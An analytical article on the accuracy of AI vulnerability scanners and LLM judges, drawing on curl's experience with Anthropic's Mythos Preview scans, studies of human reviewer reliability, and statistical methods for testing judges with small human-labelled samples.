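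A program with a logic flaw usually doesn't crash. It runs normally but gives the wrong person access, so a reviewer needs to know who was supposed to have it. The intended behavior is sometimes obvious, as when Mythos Preview found a way to forge security certificates that wolfSSL, a widely used cryptography library, would accept. It is often less obvious, and in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, Peter Stöckli, who looks for vulnerabilities at GitHub, gives the example of a library function that executes commands. Executing commands may be the function's whole purpose. It is an exploitable flaw only if it is unintended and an attacker's data can reach the function.

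Some flaws can't be judged from the code alone. In Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, Andrew Wesie, chief technology officer of the security company Theori, mentions attacks that overload a server. To decide whether a missing limit is a flaw, somebody has to know how many requests the service should handle.

Anthropic doesn't break down the 94.2% by type of bug. Most of the flaws on the dashboard's public CVE list are memory errors, so the rate may be lower for a project whose main risks are in its permissions.

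A crash also proves only that the error exists, so someone still has to judge how severe it is. Mythos Preview found a bug in the video software FFmpeg that 16 years of testing had missed. The bug lets an attacker write a few bytes outside the intended memory, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

### Five findings in curl, then forty-five

The clearest account from a maintainer is *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). Daniel Stenberg is the founder and lead developer of curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. Curl has 176,000 lines of code and runs in phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. The account describes the results of a scan of curl that somebody with access to Mythos Preview ran in May and sent to Stenberg.

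The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but only the model had confirmed them, by rereading the source code for each one. Stenberg and his colleagues spent several hours on the five and found that three were false positives about limitations already described in curl's documentation, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing, though he thinks AI tools in general are much better at finding flaws than older analysers. Five findings are too few for a useful estimate of precision, and curl was a hard target. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives.

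The same report included a claim of absence, that the scan had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. It attributed this to curl's long history of testing and its built-in defenses. Later reports show that the scan had missed some:

- In August a researcher reported a use-after-free error in curl's code for the HTTP/2 protocol. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) lists versions 7.44.0 to 8.21.0 as affected. Version 8.21.0 came out after the scan, so the error was in the code that the model had examined.
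- curl's *CVE-2026-10536* describes another use-after-free, which was in the latest release at the time of the scan. AddressSanitizer reports an error when something triggers it, but triggering it takes an option that almost nobody uses.

Both flaws are of low severity.

The scan missed other kinds of flaws too. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the curl release that followed fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old. If all 18 were already in the code in May and the model's finding was one of them, the scan's recall on that set was 1 in 18, or about 6%. This figure compares one scan with the combined work of many people and tools, and repeated scans with the same model would probably find more.

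In September, a researcher at Anthropic used a new service called OSS Scanner to find a much worse flaw in curl. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours, as Stenberg explains in *A UAF turned RCE*.

OSS Scanner lets maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves. After curl joined in late October, Anthropic sent it 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single e-mail. The model had rated 44 of them low and one medium. Stenberg gives the final verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

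- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 weren't even bugs.
- 1 was completely wrong. The model had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The firms' 94.2% is probably closer to the first measure, because it includes real bugs that maintainers don't consider worth fixing as security flaws. A reader who takes it as the share of reports that maintainers will accept as vulnerabilities could be badly misled.

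The 11% also has problems as a general estimate. Curl had recently raised its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities earlier in the year. The model also hadn't presented any of the 45 as severe, whereas the firms' work in May mostly involved severe findings. But the gap is too large to ignore. About 43% of all the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of this batch.

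### Fixed, withdrawn and duplicate entries

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a cryptographic fingerprint of the finding, so people can later verify that Anthropic hasn't changed the details. Garrity has used the ledger to question the validation figures.

In September he counted 202 fixed entries and 245 withdrawn ones, and said this made him doubt the "true positive rate", then 91.4%. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixed, 419 withdrawn and 1,654 duplicates. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but had no recorded fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), and 193 were waiting to be sent.

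Comparing fixes with withdrawals gives only weak evidence about accuracy. A finding may be withdrawn because it was wrong, because it matched a known issue, or because Anthropic edited the details and created a new entry. A finding may also remain unfixed only because the maintainers are busy. The count of fixes is uncertain too, since the dashboard gives 629 for the same date. Garrity noticed a similar gap in September, when the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202, and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger carefully enough.

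The duplicates are more informative, although they don't make the 94.2% wrong. If the model reports the same real flaw three times, all three verdicts are correct, but the firms have confirmed only one flaw, so there are fewer independent tests of the model than reviews. Duplicates also waste the recipients' time. On 8 October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers. In November it gave the total as 3,225, after excluding duplicates and some withdrawn findings. At least a third of the reports counted in October seem to have been repeats or retractions.

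Anthropic concedes some of Garrity's points. It warns on the dashboard that a firm may have wrongly classed a finding as real or false, and calls the number of confirmed findings only one proxy for impact. It considers the number of patches more reliable but slow to show progress. In May it said that high and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. It also said it was probably undercounting patches, because projects don't always announce them.

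A better test would be the share of findings that maintainers accept as vulnerabilities, among those they have finished assessing. Anthropic doesn't publish that share. It reports that maintainers have acknowledged 3,635 findings, but an acknowledgment only means that the maintainer replied.

### Who does the checking

A model can produce a report in minutes, but someone then has to spend time checking whether it is right. How much of that work falls to the maintainers depends on what the sender does before submitting the report.

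Theori built or rebuilt 28 applications with AI coding tools, scanned them for flaws, and did most of the sorting itself. Theori's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* describes how 8,827 raw detections became 434 verified findings. Software first merged the duplicates, leaving 513 distinct findings, and Theori then checked these and dropped 79. At ten minutes each, the low end of what Tencent's reviewers need for an alert, checking all 8,827 detections would have taken about 1,470 hours, compared with about 86 hours for the 513 findings.

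Theori's own verification was probably quicker than that. The company says that a single researcher did the whole project in a week. Even if the researcher spent a 40-hour week only on verification, that leaves less than five minutes for each distinct finding. Theori is also inconsistent about its method. It describes the 434 findings as "POC-verified exploitable", meaning that a small program had demonstrated each attack, but says in its caveats that nobody ran live exploits and that the verdicts rest on evidence in the code. Theori sells the scanner, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure.

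GitHub Security Lab, where Stöckli works, also uses AI agents to find flaws. A researcher checks whether each finding is real and worth reporting before a maintainer sees it. The team generally leaves out less severe flaws. It includes a proof of concept with each report, usually sends the report from a named person's account, answers questions and helps test the fix. Stöckli says the team tries to deal with false positives itself rather than leave them to maintainers, and credits this approach for a fix rate of 95%.

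For Anthropic's reports, the corresponding figure in November was 12%, or 629 fixes for 5,087 reports. The two rates aren't directly comparable because many of Anthropic's reports were recent and GitHub chooses its cases more selectively. But GitHub's approach would be hard to apply to 37,966 candidates.

Anthropic's outside firms can't keep up with the models either. Between 22 May and 2 November they reviewed about 27 findings a day, while the number of candidates grew by about 91 a day. At that pace, the firms would need roughly three years to clear the existing backlog, even if the scans stopped. Anthropic has said it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". In August it announced $35 million in credits for open-source security (TNW, 2026), some of it for automated scanning and patching. The credits may speed up fixes, but more scanning also produces more findings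 for people to check.

OSS Scanner addresses the backlog by moving the checking to maintainers who volunteer for it. This makes sense for projects with time to spare, since maintainers know their own code and rules better than an outside firm does, but few projects have much. Curl used to pay people for reporting real flaws through a bug bounty, but closed it after a wave of bad reports. Such programs are vulnerable to AI-written reports that take little effort to produce, because the sender loses nothing if a report is wrong and the project still has to read it.

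The reports then got much better, but the workload didn't fall. By late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. Somebody had to verify each one and, for every real flaw, also write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared, and publish an advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on this, and wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

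Curl refused all vulnerability reports in July, a break that Stenberg announced as the *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Since 26 October, people have had to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that volunteers can help assess them. Stenberg admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers more time to exploit those flaws before users get a fix, but says the project sees no way to avoid it.

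## How reliable the human reviewers are

Most of the results so far measure how often a judge agrees with people's opinions of the code, and experiments on code review suggest that people miss many problems.

### Looking for known flaws

In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review the same small web application by hand, and none of them found all seven of its known vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities were of three common types: SQL injection (an attacker's text becomes part of a database command), cross-site scripting (an attacker's script runs in another user's browser) and cross-site request forgery (an attacker's page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request).

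More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they may have differed partly in how willing they were to report anything. A company that picked the reviewer who found the most vulnerabilities could also end up with more false labels.

Reviewers' expectations also matter. In another experiment, developers reviewed code that didn't properly check its input. Many of those who missed the vulnerability found it after the researchers warned them that there was one, but 60 still couldn't.

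Reviewers on professional projects also miss security issues. Researchers traced 71 that had slipped through code review in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Most were specific to the programming language, such as buffer overflows, or to the subject of the code.

### The same flaw, nine months later

Severity labels are even less reliable. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' experience using it. Each scored four security problems. One was a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that an attacker exploits with a malicious PDF. About 60% of participants called this a local attack and 40% a network attack. Participants also split roughly 60 to 40 on each of the five flaws used to study "scope", which is whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

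Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their four problems, and 68% of them changed at least one severity level. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43%) changed, so the participants matched their own earlier ratings only 57% of the time. If a model matched one of them 57% of the time, that figure alone wouldn't show whether the model or the person was less reliable.

The researchers deliberately chose problems and metrics that experts argue about, so everyday ratings are probably more consistent. Two of the four problems they retested were missing protections, which an attacker couldn't exploit directly, but ratings of the other two, which were ordinary vulnerabilities, changed just as often (25 of 59). Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how well people scored the problems. People who used the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants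 had never read it. Given these results, the disagreements over severity in Project Glasswing are not very surprising.

### Seeing the model's answer first

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output without checking it enough. A reviewer can accept a wrong warning or fail to look where the system raised none, and the second mistake is the dangerous one for dismissals.

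The best experiment on how reliable human reviewers are covers general code quality, not security. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs and had 29 developers write 72 reviews. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a GPT-4 review, and some from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers presented as AI-written.

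| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems already in the review they received | none | 42% (average) | 100% |
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4 pointed out 42% of the planted problems to the developers it assisted, but they finished with about 50%, the same as developers who had no help. If they had found the remaining problems at the same rate as the unaided developers, they would have finished with about 71%. This is a rough estimate, since the problems GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people. But the assisted developers also concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had commented on. Together, their reviews covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the unaided reviews.

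The developers kept 89% of GPT-4's comments on average. The differences in time and confidence weren't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI review slowed people down or saved them time. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the person has finished reviewing.

For one program with four planted problems, GPT-4 reported none. That is close to a false "safe" verdict, but only two developers reviewed the program under that condition, too few to learn much from.

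GPT-4 is an old model, and a better one would leave fewer problems for people to find. People might also trust it more and so search less. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which security experts review code with and without a current model's verdict. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) warns against trusting AI reviews too much, citing a controlled experiment with the same pattern of results. It also cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed code changes), in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias and fatigue in reviewers among the topics that still need research. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a planned, related experiment on fixing vulnerabilities, with the hypothesis that AI help makes developers faster but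 their fixes less secure.

*Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026) tested a tool that highlights relevant keywords in a vulnerability's description to help people score its severity. Among 389 participants recruited online, the tool helped with certain kinds of flaw but didn't consistently improve accuracy, and it could make people more confident. These findings may not apply directly to security teams reviewing AI verdicts, because a written verdict is a much stronger influence than highlighted keywords and most teams don't recruit from crowdwork sites. Still, teams don't want the person checking a model to become more confident without becoming more accurate.

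In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), staff who monitor organizations for attacks ranked over-reliance on language models as a bigger concern than hallucinations.

### Cohen's kappa

Since nobody can check every label against the truth, researchers usually report how well two reviewers agree. The percentage of labels that match is misleading when nearly all the code is safe. Here are two reviewers' labels for 100 invented code changes.

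| | Reviewer B: vulnerable | Reviewer B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: vulnerable** | 1 | 2 |
| **Reviewer A: safe** | 2 | 95 |

They agree on 96 changes, or 96%. But each reviewer called 97 changes safe, so they would agree on most of them even if each had picked three "vulnerable" changes out of a hat. The expected agreement by chance is

0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9418

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers actually filled:

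κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.96 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418), or about 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The value is low because the reviewers agreed on only one of the five changes that either of them called vulnerable. If each had called half of the changes vulnerable and they had still agreed on 96, kappa would be 0.92.

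Tufano and colleagues found something similar when two developers rated the severity of problems on a three-point scale. The developers gave opposite ratings (1 and 3) to only 5% of the problems, but their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was only 0.315.

Kappa is unstable when there are few flaws. If reviewer B had agreed with A that one more change was vulnerable, kappa would have been 0.56 instead of 0.31, so it's best to publish the whole table along with kappa. Kappa also compares the reviewers only with each other, so two people who overlook the same ten flaws and agree about everything else have a kappa of 1.

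### What wrong labels do to a judge's score

The earlier project has 1,000 changes, of which 200 are vulnerable. The judge flags 180 of the vulnerable changes and 80 harmless ones, so its true recall is 90% and its true precision is 69%. Reviewers now label all 1,000 changes but miss 60 of the 200 vulnerable ones. The judge's verdicts are the same in every row of the table.

| Reviewers' mistakes | Labelled vulnerable | Of those, flagged by the judge | Measured recall | Measured precision |
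|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 180 | 90% | 69% |
| Miss 60 flaws, unrelated to the judge's misses | 140 | 126 | 90% | 48% |
| Miss 60 flaws, including all 20 that the judge misses | 140 | 140 | 100% | 54% |
| Miss 60 flaws, but none of the 20 that the judge misses | 140 | 120 | 86% | 46% |
| Miss 60 flaws and call 40 harmless changes vulnerable, both unrelated to the judge's verdicts | 180 | 130 | 72% | 50% |

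If the reviewers' misses are unrelated to the judge's, the measured recall is accurate. But measured precision drops from 69% to 48%, because each real flaw that the judge found and the reviewers missed counts as a false alarm.

In the third row, the judge misses 20 flaws that the reviewers also miss, so nobody counts them and the judge appears to catch everything. A flaw like the Android audio driver bug, which looked safe because of an ineffective check, could cause this. A judge that reproduced the reviewers' labels exactly would score 100% on both measures even though it missed 60 flaws.

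False "vulnerable" labels lower the judge's measured recall, especially when real flaws are rare. In the other project, with 20 flaws among 1,000 changes, reviewers with the same error rates would label about 14 real flaws and 49 harmless changes as vulnerable. The judge would flag 17 or 18 of those 63, so its measured recall would be 28%, even though its true recall is still 90%.

Using flaws that a company has already confirmed and fixed avoids most false "vulnerable" labels. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) collected flaws that Airbnb's engineers, hired testers and outside researchers had reported. They then tested whether models could find these flaws in the code from just before each fix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, finding 71% of 49 flaws.

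The test includes only flaws that somebody had already found. If Airbnb's engineers and testers all tend to overlook some kind of flaw, the test contains no examples of it, and a model with the same weakness loses no points. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri acknowledge that their list of flaws is incomplete, so they measure only recall and don't treat other findings as false alarms. They also used a model to screen the 49 cases, keeping a case only if the model could detect the flaw before the fix and not after. This removes ambiguous cases but may also have removed flaws that models find difficult, which would make 71% too high.

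### Getting better labels

People will always make some mistakes, but a team can avoid many of the problems above by labelling code like this:

1. Write down what counts as a vulnerability, including what access an attacker might already have. Otherwise reviewers may agree about what the code does and still give it different labels.
2. Mix flagged and passed changes in random order, and hide the judge's verdict, confidence and explanation. The reviewers shouldn't consult another model either. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used expert scientists to assess AI reviews of research papers, one expert noted having checked the validity of some items with Claude Code. Labels made that way aren't fully independent of the models they are meant to test.
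3. Have two people label every change separately, which Tencent's two rounds of review didn't do.
4. Let reviewers answer "undecided", and report those cases separately. When Sonnet 4.6 reviewed 40 of Airbnb's flawed code changes, the judge model decided that it had found 13 of the flaws and couldn't decide about 7. Its recall was therefore somewhere between 32.5% and 50%, and counting every unknown as a miss hides that range.
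5. Ask for evidence. For a flaw, this should be an input that triggers it, if possible. For a "safe" label, it should be an argument that covers every execution, with a note of which code the reviewer read.
6. Calculate kappa from the original labels, then give the disagreements to a third expert, who sees both arguments but not the judge's verdict. If the evidence doesn't settle a case, it stays undecided.

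A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. If each misses 30% of flaws and the misses are independent, both miss 9%. Suppose instead that each misses 10% of the easier half and 50% of the harder half, with independent misses within each half. Each still misses 30% overall, but both now miss 13%. The third expert never sees these flaws, which are mostly the hard ones, because the first two reviewers agreed.

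Once the labels are final, the team can compare them with the judge's verdicts. If it reopens the cases where the judge disagrees, it should also reopen a random sample of the cases where everyone agreed, for the same reason as with Tencent's alerts.

### Fifty out of fifty

Liu and Böhme followed several of these steps in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (October 2026) and got excellent agreement. Their method, Creed, has a model work out what a developer was assuming and whether the assumption holds. They tested Creed and four other methods on 50 functions with publicly known vulnerabilities. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each finding described the known vulnerability.

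To test this judge, two PhD students in security independently labelled 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing its decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50, and the judge agreed with them on 48. In the other two cases, the judge rejected a finding the students considered a match.

This is good evidence that the judge can do its job, but the job is much easier than reviewing code. The judge had the official description of the vulnerability, the developers' message about the fix and the fix itself, and only had to decide whether a finding described the same problem. Neither the judge nor the students had to decide whether any code was safe.

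Liu and Böhme attempted the harder task separately, by inspecting the first finding that Creed reported for each function. Of the 50 findings, 23 matched the known vulnerability. They judged another 14 to be other real vulnerabilities and 13 to be false alarms. Counting only the known vulnerabilities gives a precision of 46%, and including the other 14 raises it to 74%. In ten of the 13 false alarms, code elsewhere in the program prevented the problem, so someone who read only the function could easily have mislabeled the finding. The students' perfect agreement on matching isn't evidence that they would agree on questions like these.

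The students had no disagreements in 50 cases, but their true disagreement rate could still be almost 6%. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement rate is about 86% to 99.5%.

The judge could also be missing many matches despite the overall 96% agreement. The paper doesn't say how many of the 50 findings were matches. Across all five methods, roughly 13% of the 912 findings matched, so a random 50 would include about seven. If the students accepted seven and the judge accepted five of those and no others, kappa would be high, at 0.81, but the judge would have recognized only 71% of the matches.

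The judge's mistakes affected the results slightly. Creed was credited with finding 39 of the 50 vulnerabilities but had actually found 41, because the judge wrongly rejected its findings on two others. Liu and Böhme also checked every match that the judge had accepted and found only one that was wrong.

The researchers also checked the benchmark by hand. An automatic procedure had picked out functions that developers changed when fixing a vulnerability, and the researchers read 60 of these and kept 50. For the other ten, the vulnerability was somewhere else. Without that check, one in six test cases would have had the wrong label.

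### Using a scanner instead of people

Expert labels are expensive, so many researchers use a static analyser to decide whether code is secure. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation and Vulnerability Detection* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) tested how well this works on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. Each program came from a task designed to provoke one type of weakness, and the reviewers looked only for that type.

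One reviewer labelled all 1,080 programs. A second independently labelled 108 of them, one from each task, and a faculty expert settled any disagreements the two couldn't resolve by discussion. Their agreement was very high (kappa 0.94), but it was measured on only a tenth of the programs, and the other 972 labels come from one person. A program labelled "secure" might also have some other type of weakness, and so not be secure in the ordinary sense.

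The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure. The scanner Semgrep passed a similar share, 60%, but only 65% of its verdicts on individual programs matched the reviewers' labels. CodeQL passed 80% of the programs, and 61% of its verdicts matched, the same rate a scanner would get by calling every program secure.

These two figures conflict with the recall and precision in the same paper, which imply that Semgrep matched about 63% of the human labels and CodeQL about 68%. It isn't clear which scanner did better, but neither was close to the human labels. Semgrep flagged 54% of the vulnerable programs and CodeQL only 34%.

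A perfect judge would score poorly if CodeQL were the reference standard. CodeQL flagged about 214 programs, of which 143 were vulnerable, while the reviewers found about 421 vulnerable programs in total. Measured against CodeQL, a judge that flagged exactly those 421 would have a precision of 34% and a recall of 67%, while one that copied CodeQL would score 100% on both despite missing about 278 vulnerable programs.

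Requiring two scanners to agree doesn't fix this. When both flagged a program, they were right 76% of the time, but they both flagged only 30% of the vulnerable programs. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports similar problems on a different set of Python programs. Between 39% and 52% of the working programs that an analyser flagged were secure, and programs it passed were often insecure.

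## Using a small human-labelled sample to test a judge

Careful labelling takes a lot of time, but a team doesn't need to label every item its judge reviews. A few hundred labels can show how often the judge is wrong, and the team can use those error rates to interpret the judge's verdicts on thousands of other items. The team has to measure the rates rather than assume that models are too lenient or too strict, because researchers have found both.

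### Judges that approve too much

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 buggy Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models, and the labelling for five of those models took about 200 hours. About 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid, because it was incorrect or described code that wasn't in the student's program.

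Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but also rejected the most valid feedback (16.2%). Accuracy is misleading here too, because a program that approved everything would have been right 92.5% of the time.

The researchers used the judges to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The worst estimate by a single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of all 14 judges was still off by up to 14.8 points, mainly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable. Repairing most of those verdicts cut the largest error to 4.8 points. The best voting rule was a veto, which rejected feedback if at least four judges rejected it and had a largest error of 2.8 points.

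The veto's verdicts on individual items were much worse than that figure suggests, because it caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback. In 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them invalid, it would reject about 23 invalid pieces and 42 valid ones, and accept the other 52 invalid pieces. Its 6.5% rejection rate would be close to the true invalid rate of 7.5% only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. Voting can't do much about many of the missed pieces, since all 14 judges missed the same quarter or so of the invalid feedback.

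Jain and colleagues got better estimates by modeling the judges' mistakes. The share of feedback that a judge accepts depends on three numbers:

accepted = valid share × acceptance rate for valid feedback + invalid share × acceptance rate for invalid feedback

They fitted this equation to all 196 pairs of writer and judge, using the human labels to determine the error rates. Without any labels, the estimates were off by up to 15.8 points. With labels for five models, the estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 points.

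The 1.2 is an average over the six possible choices of the sixth model, while the veto's 2.8 is its worst result on any of the six, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The regression also assumes that a judge makes mistakes at the same rate whichever model wrote the feedback. The veto needed human labels too, which the researchers used to find that four was the best number of votes.

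### Judges that reject too much

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite bias. They gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the written requirement. The models couldn't run any tests.

GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in the HumanEval collection when the prompt asked only for yes or no. It rejected 58.5% when the prompt also asked for an explanation, and 73.2% when the prompt asked for both an explanation and a fix. Compared with the yes-or-no prompt, the longest prompt reduced the number of buggy programs it accepted from 4 to 0, but increased the number of correct programs it rejected from 43 to 120.

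Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that the models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. In nearly half, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. Longer prompts didn't always have the same effect, though. Mistral Small rejected fewer correct HumanEval programs when it had to explain its answer, but it accepted more than twice as many buggy ones.

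The two studies are about advice to students and whether small programs do what their descriptions say, not security, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often a judge would miss a vulnerability. Both used GPT-4o, which suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model. The direction also varies among judges of security code. BugLens dismissed many real kernel bugs, while qwen-plus labelled most functions vulnerable.

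### Turning a flag rate into a test

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test that uses a judge's measured error rates to check whether a language model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The same calculation works for code if "failure" means a vulnerable change. The test would then check whether fewer than, say, 5% of a large set of changes are vulnerable.

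1. **Choose the limit, α.** The test starts from the assumption that the true share of vulnerable changes is α or higher. Statisticians call this the null hypothesis. The code passes only if the evidence against that assumption is strong. The team also chooses how often it will accept wrongly passing code that is over the limit, usually 5% of the time.
2. **Measure the judge.** People label a small sample, and the judge reviews the same items without seeing the labels. Comparing the two gives the judge's recall, called the true positive rate (TPR) here, and its false positive rate (FPR).
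3. **Run the judge on a large sample.** Nobody labels these items. The team only records what share of them the judge flags.
4. **Convert the limit into a flag rate.** If a share R of the changes is vulnerable, the judge should flag R × TPR + (1 − R) × FPR of them. Setting R to α gives the flag rate to expect from code exactly at the limit:

   α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

5. **Subtract a safety margin.** The measured error rates could be wrong by chance, and so could the flag rate.
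6. **Compare.** The code passes if its flag rate is below α′ minus the margin.

The fourth step uses the same relationship as the regression for student feedback, with flags in place of acceptances. It works only if the judge flags vulnerable code more often than clean code. If the judge flagged 10% of each, the overall flag rate would be 10% however much of the code was vulnerable.

For a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the margin is

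1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/v + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/c ]

Here n is the number of items that only the judge reviewed, v is the number of labelled vulnerable items and c is the number of labelled clean items. The three terms under the root are the variance correction. They represent the uncertainty in the flag rate, the TPR and the FPR, and each shrinks as its sample grows. The factor is 1.645 because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean.

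Feng and colleagues tried the test on simulated data, on classifiers of toxic comments and hate speech, and on a chatbot's answers to unsafe requests. Across repeated trials, the test wrongly passed systems about as rarely as intended. They describe their guarantee on this error rate as valid for finite samples, but the proof includes an extra error that disappears only as the samples grow. They also warn that the normal approximation can be poor when the labelled sample is tiny or failures are rare, which is likely in security work.

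### A test with 200 labels

Suppose a team wants to show that fewer than 5% of its changes are vulnerable. Human reviewers have labelled 50 changes as vulnerable and 150 as clean. The judge flags 45 of the vulnerable changes and 15 of the clean ones, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 90% and its false positive rate (FPR) is 10%. It then reviews another 10,000 changes on its own.

If exactly 5% of those were vulnerable, the judge should flag 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 14%. The margin is 3.9 points, so the flag rate has to be below about 10.1% to pass. But the judge would flag 10% of the changes even if all of them were clean. Averaged over random variation in the samples, clean code would have only about a 52% chance of passing.

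The table compares this with two ways of improving the test.

| Labelled items | FPR | Flag rate expected at the 5% limit | Margin | Flag rate needed to pass | Flag rate of entirely clean code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 vulnerable, 150 clean | 10% | 14.0% | 3.9 points | 10.1% | 10% |
| 50 vulnerable, 1,500 clean | 10% | 14.0% | 1.4 points | 12.6% | 10% |
| 50 vulnerable, 150 clean | 1% | 5.5% | 1.4 points | 4.1% | 1% |

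The original test is most sensitive to errors in the FPR. At the 5% limit, 95% of the code is clean, so a one-point error in the FPR moves the expected flag rate by 0.95 points, while a one-point error in the TPR moves it by only 0.05. Collecting ten times as many labels for clean code therefore helps a lot, but ten times as many for vulnerable code would raise the passing flag rate by only about 0.01 points. Running the judge on a million changes instead of 10,000 would raise it from 10.1% to 10.2%, so more automated review can't make up for a lack of labels.

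The third row shows that a better judge helps as much as 1,350 extra labels. But an FPR of 1% means only one or two false alarms among the 150 clean changes, and the normal approximation becomes unreliable with counts that small. A team with so few false alarms should use exact binomial limits, which Feng and colleagues suggest as a future improvement.

Leaving out the uncertainty in the error rates would shrink the margin and make the test easier to pass. In the first row, the passing flag rate would rise to 13.4%, but code with exactly 5% vulnerable changes would then pass about 40% of the time instead of 5%.

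Even with the full margin, an unlucky labelled sample can cause a wrong pass. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a hate-speech classifier was wrong 41% of the time, above the limit of 30%. In a labelled sample of only 25 posts, the judge appeared to have an FPR of 53%, which raised the highest passing flag rate to about 46%. The actual flag rate was 44.7%, so the classifier passed. Three other samples of 25 gave the same judge FPRs of 0%, 8% and 16%. The researchers picked these cases because the judge-based test and direct human checking disagreed, so they aren't typical, but they show the danger of overestimating the judge's FPR. If the labels make the judge look too quick to flag clean code, the test counts real flaws as false alarms.

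### When checking by hand works better

The team could also ignore the judge and check random changes by hand. By the zero-failure bound, finding no vulnerabilities in 59 random changes is enough to show that fewer than 5% of changes are vulnerable. With 200 random changes, the team can find up to four vulnerable ones and still reach the same conclusion. The table gives each method's chance of passing code whose true rate is below the limit.

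| Method | Human labels | Chance of passing if 1% is vulnerable | Chance of passing if 2% is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 random checks, no failures | 59 | 55% | 30% |
| 200 random checks, up to four failures | 200 | 95% | 63% |
| Judge with 10% FPR | 200 | 39% | 26% |
| Judge with 10% FPR, more clean labels | 1,550 | 99% | 89% |
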